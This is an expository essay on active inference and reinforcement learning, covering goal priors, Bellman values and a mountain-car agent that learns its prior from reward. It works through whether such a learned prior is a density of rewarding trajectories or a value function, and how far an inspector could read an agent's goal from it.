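# Learned priors as densities over rewarding trajectories, and how far they reveal an agent's goals

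## Priors, rewards and trajectories in agents that plan

A planning agent is a program that predicts the outcomes of several courses of action and takes the one whose predicted outcome scores best. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, the score comes from a reward, a number that the agent receives as it acts. Active inference, a framework that began in theoretical neuroscience as an account of how brains perceive and act, uses a probability distribution instead. The distribution gives high probability to the observations that the agent is meant to bring about, and the agent acts to make its predicted future match the distribution. Researchers call this distribution a prior or a preference prior, but "goal prior" is less ambiguous.

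A designer usually writes the goal prior by hand, but an agent can also learn one. *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (Noel, van Hoof and Millidge, 2021) describes learned priors as approximating "a density map of the rewarding trajectories". If that is right, a person might be able to infer the agent's goals from the map. Judging this idea requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and a little probability.

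### States, rewards and values

A small robot stands in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with a charger on square 4. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on. Its *observation* is the reading of its position sensor, which may sometimes be wrong, so the robot needs a belief about its state, meaning a probability for each square. An *action* is a step to the left or right. A *policy*, such as "always step right", is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Active inference papers often use "policy" for a fixed sequence of actions. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call such a sequence a *plan*, which is clearer.

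A *trajectory* is the sequence of states or observations, with the actions taken, from the start of an episode to its end. The robot's shortest trajectory from square 1 is (square 1, right, square 2, right, square 3, right, square 4). Suppose the robot receives a *reward* of 1 on reaching the charger, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. The *return* is the total reward along the trajectory. It is 1 both for the direct run and for a run in which the robot first moves back and forth between squares 1 and 2 for an hour. Designers who want to penalize delay multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 and no discount on the first step, the direct run has a discounted return of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

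A *value function* maps each state to the return expected from there on. Under the best policy, and with the same discount, square 3 has a value of 1, square 2 a value of 0.9 and square 1 a value of 0.81. Nobody has to simulate whole trajectories to get these numbers, because each value follows from the one next to it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, V(s') \,\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the best policy. The value of state *s* is the immediate reward *r* plus the value of the next state *s′*, discounted by γ and averaged over chance, for the best available action *a*. One solves it by working backwards from the end. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, trace this procedure to Zermelo's 1913 proof that chess has optimal strategies. They also give an everyday example: to get to the grocery store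 I need to drive, and to drive I should first put my shoes on. Putting on shoes has value here only because it leads to the groceries, and square 3 likewise has a high value although the robot earns no reward there.

### Two meanings of "prior"

For a quantity that comes in separate values, such as the number of a square, a distribution is just a list of probabilities. Position in metres varies continuously, and any exact position has probability zero. A probability *density* gets round this by giving probability per unit of length, so that the probability of a range is the area under the curve:

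$$P(a \le y \le b) = \int_a^b p(y)\, dy$$

The whole area is 1. A density can therefore rise in one place only if it falls in another.

In ordinary statistics, a prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence. The robot, switched on in the dark, might give each of the four squares a probability of 0.25, then update those probabilities after its first sensor reading. Such a prior can be wrong, and evidence corrects it.

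A goal prior, by contrast, stays fixed when it disagrees with the agent's predictions, and the agent looks for actions that change the predictions. For example, the robot may be certain that it stands on square 1 while its goal prior puts nearly all its probability on square 4. This mismatch does not mean that a forecast was wrong. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes it as a contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent.

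One agent can have both kinds of prior. The agent in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) learns from scratch to swing a pendulum upright. It revises its prior over neural network weights as data arrive, but never revises its preference prior over observations. *Active Inference* (2026), a proposal for profiling agency in AI systems, matches the two kinds of prior to what philosophers call beliefs and desires, though theorists have argued over whether beliefs and desires can be treated as one thing.

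### Why a goal can be a probability

The word "surprise" has a technical sense in this literature: the surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. An agent that avoids outcomes with high surprise under its goal prior will seek out the ones to which the prior gives high probability. The logarithm of the prior then does the job of a reward, and Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, note that one could read a reward function as a log prior preference or the other way round. To turn a reward *R* into a goal prior *C*, take exponentials and divide by their sum:

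$$C(s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta R(s)\right)}{\sum_{s'} \exp\left(\beta R(s')\right)}$$

The number β sets how strongly the prior favours reward. In the corridor, where the charger on square 4 has a reward of 1 and every other square has 0, β = 1 gives the charger a probability of 0.48 and each other square 0.17. With β = 5, the charger gets 0.98. Da Costa and colleagues show that as β grows without limit, only the states with the highest reward keep any probability. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the prior, because it depends only on the differences between rewards.

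The formula also works for whole trajectories, with the return in place of the reward. Da Costa and colleagues use it to define a preference distribution over trajectories, which is the simplest sense in which a prior could be a map of rewarding trajectories. But this distribution covers every sequence of squares, including ones no robot could follow, such as 1, 4, 1, 4. Because a return is a sum, the distribution splits into a separate factor for each time step, so it contains no information about which square leads to which. An agent with this prior has to get the route from its model of the corridor.

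Matching a distribution also differs slightly from maximising a reward. Sajid and colleagues explain that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a prior divides its time among outcomes in proportion to their prior probability. A distribution can also express goals that are awkward to state as "more is better". For example, a bell curve centred on 20 degrees can express the goal of keeping a room near that temperature.

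How much an inspector could learn from a goal prior depends heavily on the quantity it is defined over. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) treats reward as a separate observation channel and places the prior on that channel. Such a prior shows only that the agent prefers high reward, which the inspector could already assume. Nuijten and de Vries instead make the prior proportional to the exponential of a known reward function of the ordinary observations, so it peaks where the pendulum is upright, and an inspector could plot and understand it. The peak is about 7 nats above the rest (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), which makes the goal roughly 1,100 times as probable as anything else.

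### An objective in two parts

An agent with a goal prior needs a measure of how far its predictions are from it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,q \,\|\, p\,] = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from *q*, of the logarithm of how much more probable each outcome is under *q* than under *p*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping *q* and *p* generally changes it. For the corridor prior with β = 5, a plan that leaves the robot on square 1 for certain has a divergence of about 5.0 nats from the prior. A plan that puts it on square 4 with probability 0.9 and on square 3 with probability 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.2 nats.

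Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, built an objective for action on this measure and named it the *free energy of the expected future*. They start from the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. For a plan π and one future moment, it comes approximately to

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid \pi)}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,q(y \mid x) \,\|\, \tilde p(y)\,\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(y \mid \pi)}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,q(x \mid y) \,\|\, q(x \mid \pi)\,\right]$$

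where *x* is the hidden state, *y* the observation, *q* the agent's own predictions and beliefs, and *p̃* the goal prior. The agent adds this up over the moments it can foresee, its planning horizon, and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

The goal term, before the minus sign, is the distance between the predicted observations and the goal prior, averaged over the states the agent expects to pass through. It biases the agent towards plans that should produce preferred observations.

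The information-seeking term, after the minus sign, is the expected information gain. It measures how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the state. Because the term is subtracted, plans expected to produce more informative observations score better. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries test their agents in a T-shaped maze where the reward lies in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which. If the agent starts with even odds on the arms, visiting the cue provides log 2, or about 0.69, nats of information about the reward's location, although the cue is not part of the goal.

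Agents can also seek information about how the world works, such as the parameters of their own model, and this can determine whether they learn a task. In the tenth episode of training, Nuijten and de Vries's agent kept a pendulum upright for 75% of the steps. The same agent without the information-seeking terms did so for 0%. The goal lay beyond its planning horizon, so every future it could simulate scored equally under the goal prior, and it stayed near its start. On a cart-pole task, where random movement reaches the goal often enough, both versions reached 89%.

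The more common variant in the active inference literature is the *expected free energy*. It has the same information-seeking term as the free energy of the expected future, but its goal term is the average surprise of the predicted observations under the goal prior. The KL divergence in the free energy of the expected future also subtracts the entropy, or spread, of the predicted observations, so an agent that minimises this quantity also mildly favours states whose observations it cannot predict well. Many papers split the expected free energy differently, into risk (the divergence of predicted from preferred states), ambiguity (how noisy the observations would be) and, where the agent is still learning its model, novelty. In all these versions, the goal prior appears in only one term, and the agent's behaviour also depends on the others.

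### Given and learned priors

A *given* prior is one that the designer writes. *JAXbounce (2026)*, a benchmark modelled on the video game Pong, has a typical one, a bell curve over the single observation channel that registers collisions. Given priors are still the norm. Torresan and colleagues say that designers generally have to specify the preferences in advance. Nuijten and de Vries still give their agent the reward function from which its goal prior follows, though the agent learns nearly everything else.

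A prior that marks only the final goal is a problem even in the corridor. If the robot on square 1 looks only one step ahead, the goal term gives it no reason to move, because squares 1 and 2 are equally improbable under the prior. It needs either a longer planning horizon or a prior that also marks the route to the goal.

A designer who knows a good route can build it into the agent by hand. Torresan and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid, comparing ten agents given a single definite target for every time step with ten given only the final goal. All ten agents with step-by-step targets reached the far corner in every episode from the eighth on. The agents with only the final goal took longer and kept failing in some episodes, but they learned more about how the grid worked. The method fails when the designer does not know a good route, which is true in most of the interesting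 cases.

A *learned* prior is one that the agent acquires from reward, demonstrations or experience. If the corridor robot learns its prior from reward using the Bellman equation, it comes to rank square 3 above square 2 and square 2 above square 1, so it needs to look only one step ahead. Sajid and colleagues describe agents that learn, without any reward signal, which outcomes they can achieve and take those as their preferences. They add that the niche in which such an agent settles may look perverse, even reward-minimising, from the standpoint of reinforcement learning.

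Noel and colleagues argue that goal priors make an agent's decisions "partially explainable", to the extent that people understand the priors. This is easy to accept for a given prior, because the designer wrote the goal down and an inspector can read it. Nobody writes the goal into a learned prior. The robot's learned prior would be high on squares 2 and 3, which hold no reward, as well as at the charger. Can an inspector who sees only the learned prior identify the agent's goal?

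## The mountain-car agent that learned its prior from reward

The agent Noel and colleagues built is a good place to look for an answer because it observes only two numbers, so its whole learned prior fits on one plot. It developed from Noel's master's thesis in biorobotics at Delft University of Technology.

### An engine too weak for the hill

Mountain car is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag near the top of the hill to its right, but its engine is too weak for the climb. It must first back up the hill on the left to gain momentum on the way down. The reward is sparse, meaning that the agent earns nothing for progress along the way. Until the car first reaches the flag, the agent cannot use reward to tell a useful swing to the left from a pointless one.

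In the version from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of such problems, the track runs from position −1.2 to 0.6, with the valley floor at about −0.52 and the flag at 0.45. Each step at full throttle adds 0.0015 to the car's velocity, while gravity subtracts 0.0025 where the slope is steepest. A car that starts from rest on the valley floor and drives right at full throttle stalls near position −0.05, about halfway to the flag, and rolls back. The car must therefore swing backward to gain speed, and the fastest solution takes about 70 simulation steps. Distance to the flag, the obvious measure of progress, is misleading for much of the journey.

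### How the agent plans

The agent has a learned model of the car's behaviour and a planner that uses it. In the model, an encoder turns the current observation into a belief about the hidden state, and a decoder turns hidden states into predicted observations. A recurrent transition model, which carries memory from one step to the next, predicts how the hidden state will change under an action.

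The planner samples sequences of actions. For each one, the transition model simulates the hidden states that would follow, and the decoder predicts the position and velocity the car would have at each step. The agent scores these predicted futures and acts on the plans that score best. It learns while it drives, and Noel and colleagues report that it uses very little computation and performs about as well as reinforcement learning methods that train offline.

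The score is the free energy of the expected future, so a plan scores well if it is expected to lead to observations that the goal prior favours and to teach the agent something. Tschantz and colleagues used the same objective a year earlier, with the prior on the reward channel. Noel and colleagues place the prior on the car's position and velocity, so it can differ between situations even when the reward is still far off.

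### Learning the prior step by step

The goal prior affects the score only through the divergence between predicted observations and the prior, so Noel and colleagues don't need to write the prior out as a distribution. Instead, they train a small network to output a number that replaces the divergence.

The network, *U*(*y*), has 40 hidden units. It takes an observation *y*, here the position and velocity, and returns a number between −1 and 1. A high output means that the observation tends to lead to reward. The agent uses 1 − *U*(*y*) as its distance from the prior, which is 0 for the best possible observation and 2 for the worst. The cost of a plan π then comes to roughly

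$$G(\pi) \approx \sum_{\tau} \Big( \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - U(y_\tau)\,\right] - I_\tau \Big)$$

where τ runs over the simulated steps, the expectation is over the observations that the agent predicts, and *I* is the information it expects to gain at that step.

Each time a reward arrives, the agent trains the network towards Bellman targets. The target for an observation is the reward plus the discounted output for the next observation:

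$$U(y_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, U(y_{t+1}), \qquad \gamma = 0.995$$

Suppose the flag has a score of 1 and no other reward occurs. The target is then 0.995 for an observation one step before the flag, about 0.95 for one ten steps before it, and about 0.70 for one seventy steps before it. The corresponding costs, 1 − *U*, are 0.005, 0.05 and 0.30. If a network fitted these targets exactly, the agent's cost would fall gradually along the whole route to the flag.

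The discount factor matters a lot here. With the factor of 0.9 from the corridor example, an observation seventy steps before the flag would have a target of about 0.0006, which a small network could hardly distinguish from zero. There would be a slope only near the flag, and the learned prior would be little better than one that marks the flag alone.

The network has nothing to learn from until the first reward arrives, so something else has to bring the car to the flag for the first time. The procedure also doesn't ensure that the network's outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities in a distribution must, so the result may not be a density.

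### How far ahead the agent has to look

Noel and colleagues compared 30 agents that had a given prior with 30 that had a learned one. Agents with the given prior succeeded when they planned 90 simulation steps ahead but failed when they planned 60 steps ahead. Agents with the learned prior succeeded with planning horizons well below the 70 steps that the fastest solution takes.

The failure at 60 steps makes sense because a prior that marks only the flag assigns no value to swinging backwards. No simulated future of 60 steps from the valley floor reaches the flag, so the simulations don't show that the swing helps. A plain bell curve over position may even mislead the agent, since every step to the right brings the car closer to the curve's peak until the car stalls. The learned prior assigns value to the swing itself, so the agent can look a short way ahead, choose the future that scores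 best and repeat this until it reaches the flag.

A similar result holds in grid mazes. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On efficient computation in active inference*, were looking for a way to avoid deep planning, which quickly becomes unaffordable: with eight actions and a horizon of 15 steps, an agent has about 35 trillion plans to consider. In one of their mazes, an agent that knows only the final goal has to plan the whole eight-step route before it can find the best move. Their remedy is to learn a desirability *c* for each observation *o*, using a rule from control theory:

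$$\text{change in } c(o) = \eta \left[\, e^{r}\, c(o') - c(o) \,\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward and *o′* is the next observation. The learning rate η falls over time, so later experience changes the estimates less. With a prior learned this way, the agent needs to plan only one step ahead.

Suppose that every step in the corridor has a cost of 1, the charger's desirability stays at 1 and the robot always steps right. The desirabilities of squares 1 to 4 then settle at about 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Paul and colleagues exponentiate these values and divide each result by the total, which gives probabilities of about 0.17, 0.18, 0.23 and 0.43. Unlike *U*, this is a proper distribution over observations, but it has the same useful property of rising at every step towards the goal. An inspector would see more than half of the probability on squares where the robot has no reason to stay.

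Paul and colleagues' other agent keeps its prior simple. Once it has found the goal, it puts all its preference there, then evaluates each action by working backwards from the end of the planning horizon. Its computation grows only in proportion to the horizon, the number of states and the number of actions. The agent needs the same information about the route, but recomputes it during planning instead of storing it in the prior. I expect a person would find its prior much easier to read, so the difficulty of reading a learned prior comes partly from the decision to store the route in it.

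Giving an agent targets along the route can also reduce exploration. In the three-by-three grid of Torresan and colleagues, 6 of the 256 possible plans lead to the goal. Agents with a target for each step settled on one of the six, while agents with only the final goal eventually discovered all six. Knowing the alternatives might help if an obstacle blocked one of the paths. The comparison with mountain car is loose because the grid targets were handwritten and tied to particular time steps. A learned prior like *U* ranks situations regardless of when they occur, so it restricts the agent less.

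### A plot of the learned prior

Since the car's state is only a position and a velocity, Noel and colleagues could draw the learned cost in contour plots with one variable on each axis. The plots show that a state near the flag can cost more than one farther away if the car near the flag is too slow to finish the climb and still has to swing back.

Two stationary cars in the Gym version of the task show why. One is at position 0, about halfway up the right-hand hill. The other is at −1.0 on the left-hand hill, slightly lower and more than three times as far from the flag. The car at position 0 rolls backwards even at full throttle, but the car at −1.0 can accelerate downhill, cross the valley and reach the flag in one run. An accurate map of what leads to reward therefore has to give the car at −1.0 a lower cost, whereas a bell curve around the flag would give it a higher one.

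This is good evidence that the network learned something about the dynamics of the task, but it also makes the plot harder to read than a plot of a given prior. A reader who knows that the car has to reach a flag can make sense of the low costs on the left and even work out the route from them, but any other reader would see several attractive regions and have to guess which one the car was ultimately trying to reach.

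*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) contains a comparable plot. Its agent divides the mountain-car problem into 100 discrete states and learns a successor representation, a table of how often it can expect to visit each state from each of the others. The agent uses this table to compute a value for every state, and the states closest to the goal have the highest values. The paper calls these values a value function, although they come from an active inference agent and play much the same role as the map that Noel and colleagues call a prior.

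### Which part of the objective solves the task

Noel and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the agent to see what each contributed. Agents solved the task with only the information-seeking term but almost never with only the goal term.

This is largely because the agent has to reach the flag before the prior can learn anything about it, and a car following an untrained prior has little reason to build up momentum. Curiosity provides a reason, because the agent's model is still uncertain about high speeds and steep slopes. But the ablation also shows that an agent with no goal can reach the flag through curiosity alone, so reaching it is weak evidence about the prior. Someone who inspected only the learned prior would miss this part of the objective.

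The horizon experiment is better evidence that the learned prior matters, if both types of agent had the same information-seeking term. But if curiosity alone can solve the task, it is unclear why agents with a given prior and a 60-step horizon failed. The given prior may have worked against curiosity by rewarding the car for staying as far up the right-hand slope as it could get.

The closest later test of the ablation fits this explanation. Nuijten and de Vries ran their agent on mountain car with a given prior and a horizon of only 40 steps. In the tenth episode, the full agent reached the flag with all ten random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's chance events), while the agent without the information-seeking terms reached it with none. An agent with a given prior can therefore succeed despite a short horizon. But their prior makes all observations far from the flag equally improbable,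 so it does not pull the car in the wrong direction. The information-seeking terms can then lead the car to build up speed until the flag falls within the horizon, and the goal term can guide it the rest of the way.

They also varied the weight of curiosity relative to the goal. The agent reached the flag on all six seeds with weights from a tenth to ten times the usual one, but on none of them with a weight of zero. On this task, having some curiosity seems to matter much more than the exact amount.

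Their other results give reason for caution about using mountain car as a test. A policy that picked full throttle left or right at random, and held each choice for ten steps, reached the flag in 72% of episodes. Even the agent without curiosity reached it in the first episode with five of the ten seeds, while its model was still random, but never after the second episode. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that mountain car supports only the narrow claim that an agent without the information-seeking terms stops exploring once its model is accurate. The success of curiosity alone in the 2021 ablation is less impressive given that persistent random driving often solves the problem too. The same may be true of another result from Noel and colleagues, that noise in the observations improved their agent's performance.

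Nuijten and de Vries also give an example of a prior that does explain behaviour. They let episodes continue after the car reached the flag, and found that their agent spent 66% of the steps of the second episode in the goal region but only 38% in the tenth. The share fell even though the agent had improved. Its prior peaks at the flag, which stands on a slope just below the hilltop, and the improved agent was trying to stop there. A less precise agent lets the car roll over the top and come to rest at the end of the track, which also counts as the goal region. Anyone who had plotted the prior could have predicted that the agent would try to stop on the slope.

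### The two claims and their limits

Noel and colleagues use the phrase "a density map of the rewarding trajectories" in their discussion, and they claim in their broader impact statement that priors make decisions "partially explainable."

The contour plots give the density-map claim some support, because they show low costs along the route as well as at its end. But they don't establish what the map measures. *U* scores one position and velocity at a time, without recording the trajectory that led there. A good score might mean that many rewarding trajectories pass through a state, or that few do but reward follows soon afterwards. Bellman targets depend on how much reward follows and how soon, not on the number of trajectories, so "density" may be too strong a word for what the training procedure produces.

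I think the word "partially" in the explainability claim is justified. A person can look at the plot and see why a car near the flag would turn back. However, the experiments measure how well the agents drive and don't test whether people can predict an agent's decisions from its prior. Mountain car is also a very favourable case because it has two easily understood variables and a goal the reader already knows.

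Noel and colleagues were unsure how general the approach was, and whether it would carry over to images and more complex dynamics. Images are the most obvious problem, because a network that scores thousands of pixels has far more ways to pick up on something irrelevant than one that scores two numbers, which can learn from a few successful runs.

Later work suggests that agents can learn preferences from images, though with a different method and some help. *R-AIF* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on robot tasks with camera images, continuous actions and sparse rewards. It rejected the two usual ways to specify a goal. A goal image gives the agent too little guidance along the way and is impractical when the goal varies, and a handwritten distribution is impractical in realistic tasks.

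Their agent learns its preference with a recurrent network instead. The network encodes an image into a hidden state and predicts which hidden states would come next in a successful run, without reference to the actions that would produce them. Training starts with a small set of demonstrations. The agent then sorts its own experience into successes and failures and trains the network to predict states closer to those it has marked as desirable. These predictions give the agent a nearby target at each moment, much as the mountain-car agent has a slope to follow.

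Nguyen and colleagues report higher rewards, more stable behaviour and more frequent success than earlier active inference agents and DreamerV3, a strong reinforcement learning system that also plans with a learned model. This partly answers the doubt about images, at least for robot tasks with some demonstrations available. It helps much less with explainability. The preference now covers hidden states whose coordinates the network learned during training, and it changes with the agent's latest observations, so a person can no longer inspect a fixed map of position and velocity.

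## Whether the learned map is a density or a value function

A density map of rewarding trajectories would show how often those trajectories pass through each situation, while a value function shows how much reward an agent can expect from each situation onwards. Both tend to be high along a good route, but they differ even in the four-square corridor. Every rewarding run from square 1 crosses all four squares, and a robot that dawdles visits the early squares more than once, so a density map would be at least as high on square 1 as on the charger. The value function, however, is lowest on square 1 and rises with every step towards the charger.

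Mountain car shows the same contrast. Every rewarding trajectory starts on the valley floor and spends the most time steps where the car is slow. A density map would therefore be high around the start and at the top of the leftward swing, where the car turns round. But the Bellman targets that Noel and colleagues used to train their network *U* rise steadily along the route, from about 0.70 at the start to 1 at the flag, as a value function does. One can still build a true density of rewarding trajectories, and doing so shows what *U* leaves out.

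### What *U* needs before it is a density

The learned prior is only implicit in *U*. Noel and colleagues assume that the cost 1 − *U*(*y*) is roughly proportional to the divergence between the predicted observations and this prior, as long as the agent is not too far from what the prior makes likely. The proportionality can't hold everywhere, because the divergence has no upper limit and the cost never exceeds 2.

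The agent's cost for a plan is 1 − *U* minus the information it expects to gain, so the scale of 1 − *U* affects how much reward the agent will give up to learn something. The argument that only the location of the lowest cost matters for choosing a plan would be right if 1 − *U* were the whole cost.

One can still work backwards to the prior that *U* implies. The agent's decoder predicts observations with a fixed spread. If the spread is narrow, the divergence is close to −log *p̃*(*y*) plus a constant, where *p̃* is the prior. Solving for the prior gives

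$$\tilde p(y) = \frac{\exp\left(U(y)/c\right)}{\int_D \exp\left(U(y')/c\right) dy'}$$

This is the formula that turns a reward into a goal prior, with *U* replacing the reward and an integral replacing the sum. The integral is finite only if the domain *D* is bounded, because *U* never falls below −1 and so the exponential never gets close to zero, however far away the observation is. Mountain car's domain is bounded because the track has two ends and the simulator caps the car's speed.

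The scale constant *c* is a bigger problem, because nothing in the training procedure determines it. The density at the flag is about 1.3 times the density at the start of the route if *c* = 1, and about 19 times if *c* = 0.1. A contour plot of *U* looks the same in both cases, so it shows which observations the agent prefers but not how strongly.

Even with all these additions, *p̃* is a distribution over single observations. Control as inference, an approach closely related to active inference, treats decision-making as probabilistic reasoning. *Decision, Inference, and Information* explains that control as inference assigns costs to whole trajectories, whereas active inference expresses preferences as priors over observations. Noel and colleagues learn a prior over observations but describe it as a density of trajectories. Multiplying the prior's values along a trajectory would not resolve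 this mismatch, because *U* at each step already includes the reward at the end, so the product would count that reward repeatedly.

### Building the density of rewarding trajectories

The construction starts from base behaviour, the trajectories an agent produces before reward influences them. Let *p*₀(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under base behaviour. The next step keeps each trajectory with a probability that increases with its return, and discards the rest.

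Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets this up with a yes-or-no variable for each time step, which works like a coin toss. The coin comes up heads with probability exp(*r*), where *r* is the reward for that step. A trajectory survives only if every toss comes up heads. For exp(*r*) to be a probability, the reward must be zero or negative, which one can arrange by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward. The chances of the separate tosses multiply, so the probability that a whole trajectory survives is the exponential of its return. The survivors then have the distribution

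$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\, \exp\left(R(\tau)/T\right)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau} p_0(\tau)\, \exp\left(R(\tau)/T\right)$$

Here *R*(τ) is the return and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *temperature* *T* sets how strict the selection is. In a deterministic environment, lowering *T* towards zero leaves only the highest-return trajectories that the base behaviour can produce.

This is a density of rewarding trajectories in the plain sense of the words. It is also the solution to an optimisation problem. An identity that Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, use in their proofs implies that *p*\* is the distribution *p* with the highest value of

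$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[R(\tau)\right] - T\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p \,\|\, p_0\,\right]$$

*p*\* is the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to base behaviour. The second term is essential. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that without this penalty, a controller free to choose any next state would always pick the one with the lowest cost.

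Because *p*\* depends on base behaviour as well as reward, it can mislead an inspector about the goal. Suppose the corridor robot's base behaviour is to step left or right at random. The direct run from square 1 takes three steps and has a base probability of 1/8. A run that returns to square 1 once before continuing takes five steps and has a base probability of 1/32. Without discounting, both runs have a return of 1, so the reweighting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the direct run is four times as probable under *p*\*. This difference comes entirely from base behaviour, but an inspector might conclude that the reward favoured speed.

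Comparing the two distributions removes this effect. The *log ratio* of a trajectory is the logarithm of its probability after reward has acted divided by its probability under base behaviour:

$$\log \frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)} = \frac{R(\tau)}{T} - \log Z$$

It is the same for the two corridor runs, as it should be. In general, it equals the return apart from an unknown scale and constant. An inspector therefore also needs to know the base behaviour to read a goal from a learned density.

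### Forward and backward factors

*U* assigns a number to each situation, so a fair comparison requires the share of *p*\* at a single state. To find it, fix a time *t* and add up the probabilities of all trajectories that are in state *s* at that time. If the future depends on the past only through the present state, the sum splits into two factors:

$$p^*_t(s) = \frac{f_t(s)\; b_t(s)}{Z}$$

The *forward factor* *f* measures how often base behaviour reaches the state, with extra weight for routes that collect reward on the way. If all the reward comes at the end, *f* is the frequency of visits. The *backward factor* *b* measures the reward still to come. It is the average of exp(remaining return / *T*) over the ways base behaviour might continue from the state.

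Levine computes the backward factor by working back from the end of the episode. The factor is the probability of surviving all the remaining coin tosses from a given state and action. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so the factor is not a probability density over states and actions, as Levine notes. Its logarithm obeys a soft version of the Bellman equation, in which actions nearly as good as the best one also contribute to the value. When rewards are large, the soft version is almost the same as the ordinary one.

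Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, gives the clearest separation of the two influences. In his problems, each state has a cost *q*, and a controller can change the probability of moving from one state to another. It pays for each change according to the KL divergence between the altered probabilities and the original ones. If *v*(*s*) is the lowest expected total cost from state *s*, then *z*(*s*) = exp(−*v*(*s*)) is the backward factor for that state, which control theorists call its desirability. It satisfies

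$$z(s) = e^{-q(s)} \sum_{s'} p_0(s' \mid s)\, z(s')$$

The equation contains no maximum over actions, so ordinary linear algebra can solve it. The best controller then moves to the next state *s′* with probability

$$p^*(s' \mid s) = \frac{p_0(s' \mid s)\, z(s')}{\sum_{k} p_0(k \mid s)\, z(k)}$$

The first term in the numerator describes base behaviour and doesn't depend on the costs. The second describes how good the next state is and doesn't depend on the current state.

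In the corridor, base behaviour is again random stepping, and a step left from square 1 leaves the robot where it is. Every step before the charger costs 1. The desirabilities of squares 1 to 4 are then about 0.008, 0.037, 0.19 and 1. On square 2, the random robot steps right half the time, while the controlled robot does so with probability 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.008), or about 96%.

The negative logarithms of these desirabilities are 4.8, 3.3, 1.7 and 0, roughly 1.6 times the number of steps to the charger. Todorov found the same pattern on a grid. With a penalty of 1 per step, the values were almost exactly proportional to the shortest path lengths. With a penalty of 50, dividing the values by 50 and rounding down gave the path lengths. A backward factor is thus close to a map of distance from the goal. It depends on what base behaviour does after reaching a state, but not on how often it gets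 there.

Todorov's rule for learning desirabilities from experience has the same form as the one Paul and colleagues used in their grid mazes. Their agent also normalises the desirabilities, but this doesn't supply the missing forward factor, so its prior still isn't a count of rewarding trajectories.

*U* is also a backward factor. Levine explains that discounting by γ has the same effect as ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at every step, with no further reward. Noel and colleagues set γ to 0.995, which corresponds to a 0.5% chance of ending at each step. If the flag is worth 1 and there are no other rewards, the target is 0.70 at seventy steps from the flag, which is the probability that the car gets there before the episode ends. In that case, *U* estimates the chance of success from a given position and velocity. To get a density of rewarding trajectories, one would have to multiply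 this chance by how often the car reaches that position and velocity, and the Bellman targets don't include that frequency.

### Good states that base behaviour rarely visits

The missing factor can reverse the ranking of states. Suppose an agent passes through one of three states, A, B or C, on the way to a goal, and then either succeeds or fails.

| State | Visits under base behaviour | Success rate from there | Share of all successes | Share of successes divided by visits |
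|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 36% | 3.6 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 64% | 0.7 |
| C | 0% | 100% | 0% | undefined |

Out of 100 runs, 5 succeed through A and 9 through B. B accounts for 64% of the successes, although a run through A is five times as likely to succeed. Someone who used the density to decide where the agent should go would choose B, the worst of the three states. The best state, C, has a density of zero because no run goes there.

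Dividing the share of successes by the share of visits restores the five-to-one ratio between A and B. This is the same correction as the log ratio, applied to states instead of whole trajectories. It doesn't help with C, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Todorov's controller has the same limitation, since it can only rescale the probability of a move, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

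Stricter selection doesn't solve the problem either. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the temperature is 1, B has 85% of the density. As the temperature approaches zero, B's share falls only to 64%, the figure in the table.

An accurate value function would rank C first. But the agent gets Bellman targets only for observations it has made, so if it has never visited C, the output of *U* there is the network's extrapolation.

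Even the five-to-one ratio only compares how well *base behaviour* does from A and from B. Suppose success from B depends on a choice that base behaviour gets right one time in ten. A better agent could then succeed from B every time, and a value function for the best policy would rate A no higher than B. Noel and colleagues compute their targets from the observations that followed, so *U* reflects how well the agent has driven so far. The map can change as the driving improves, even though the reward stays the same.

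A density fitted to successful behaviour can mislead in another way if its shape is too simple. Levine gives an example for methods that fit a policy to sampled actions weighted by their return. The actions −1 and +1 earn a high reward, and the action 0 earns a low one. A single bell curve fitted to the weighted samples is centred on 0, so anyone who took its peak for the goal would pick the worst action.

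### How chance distorts the density

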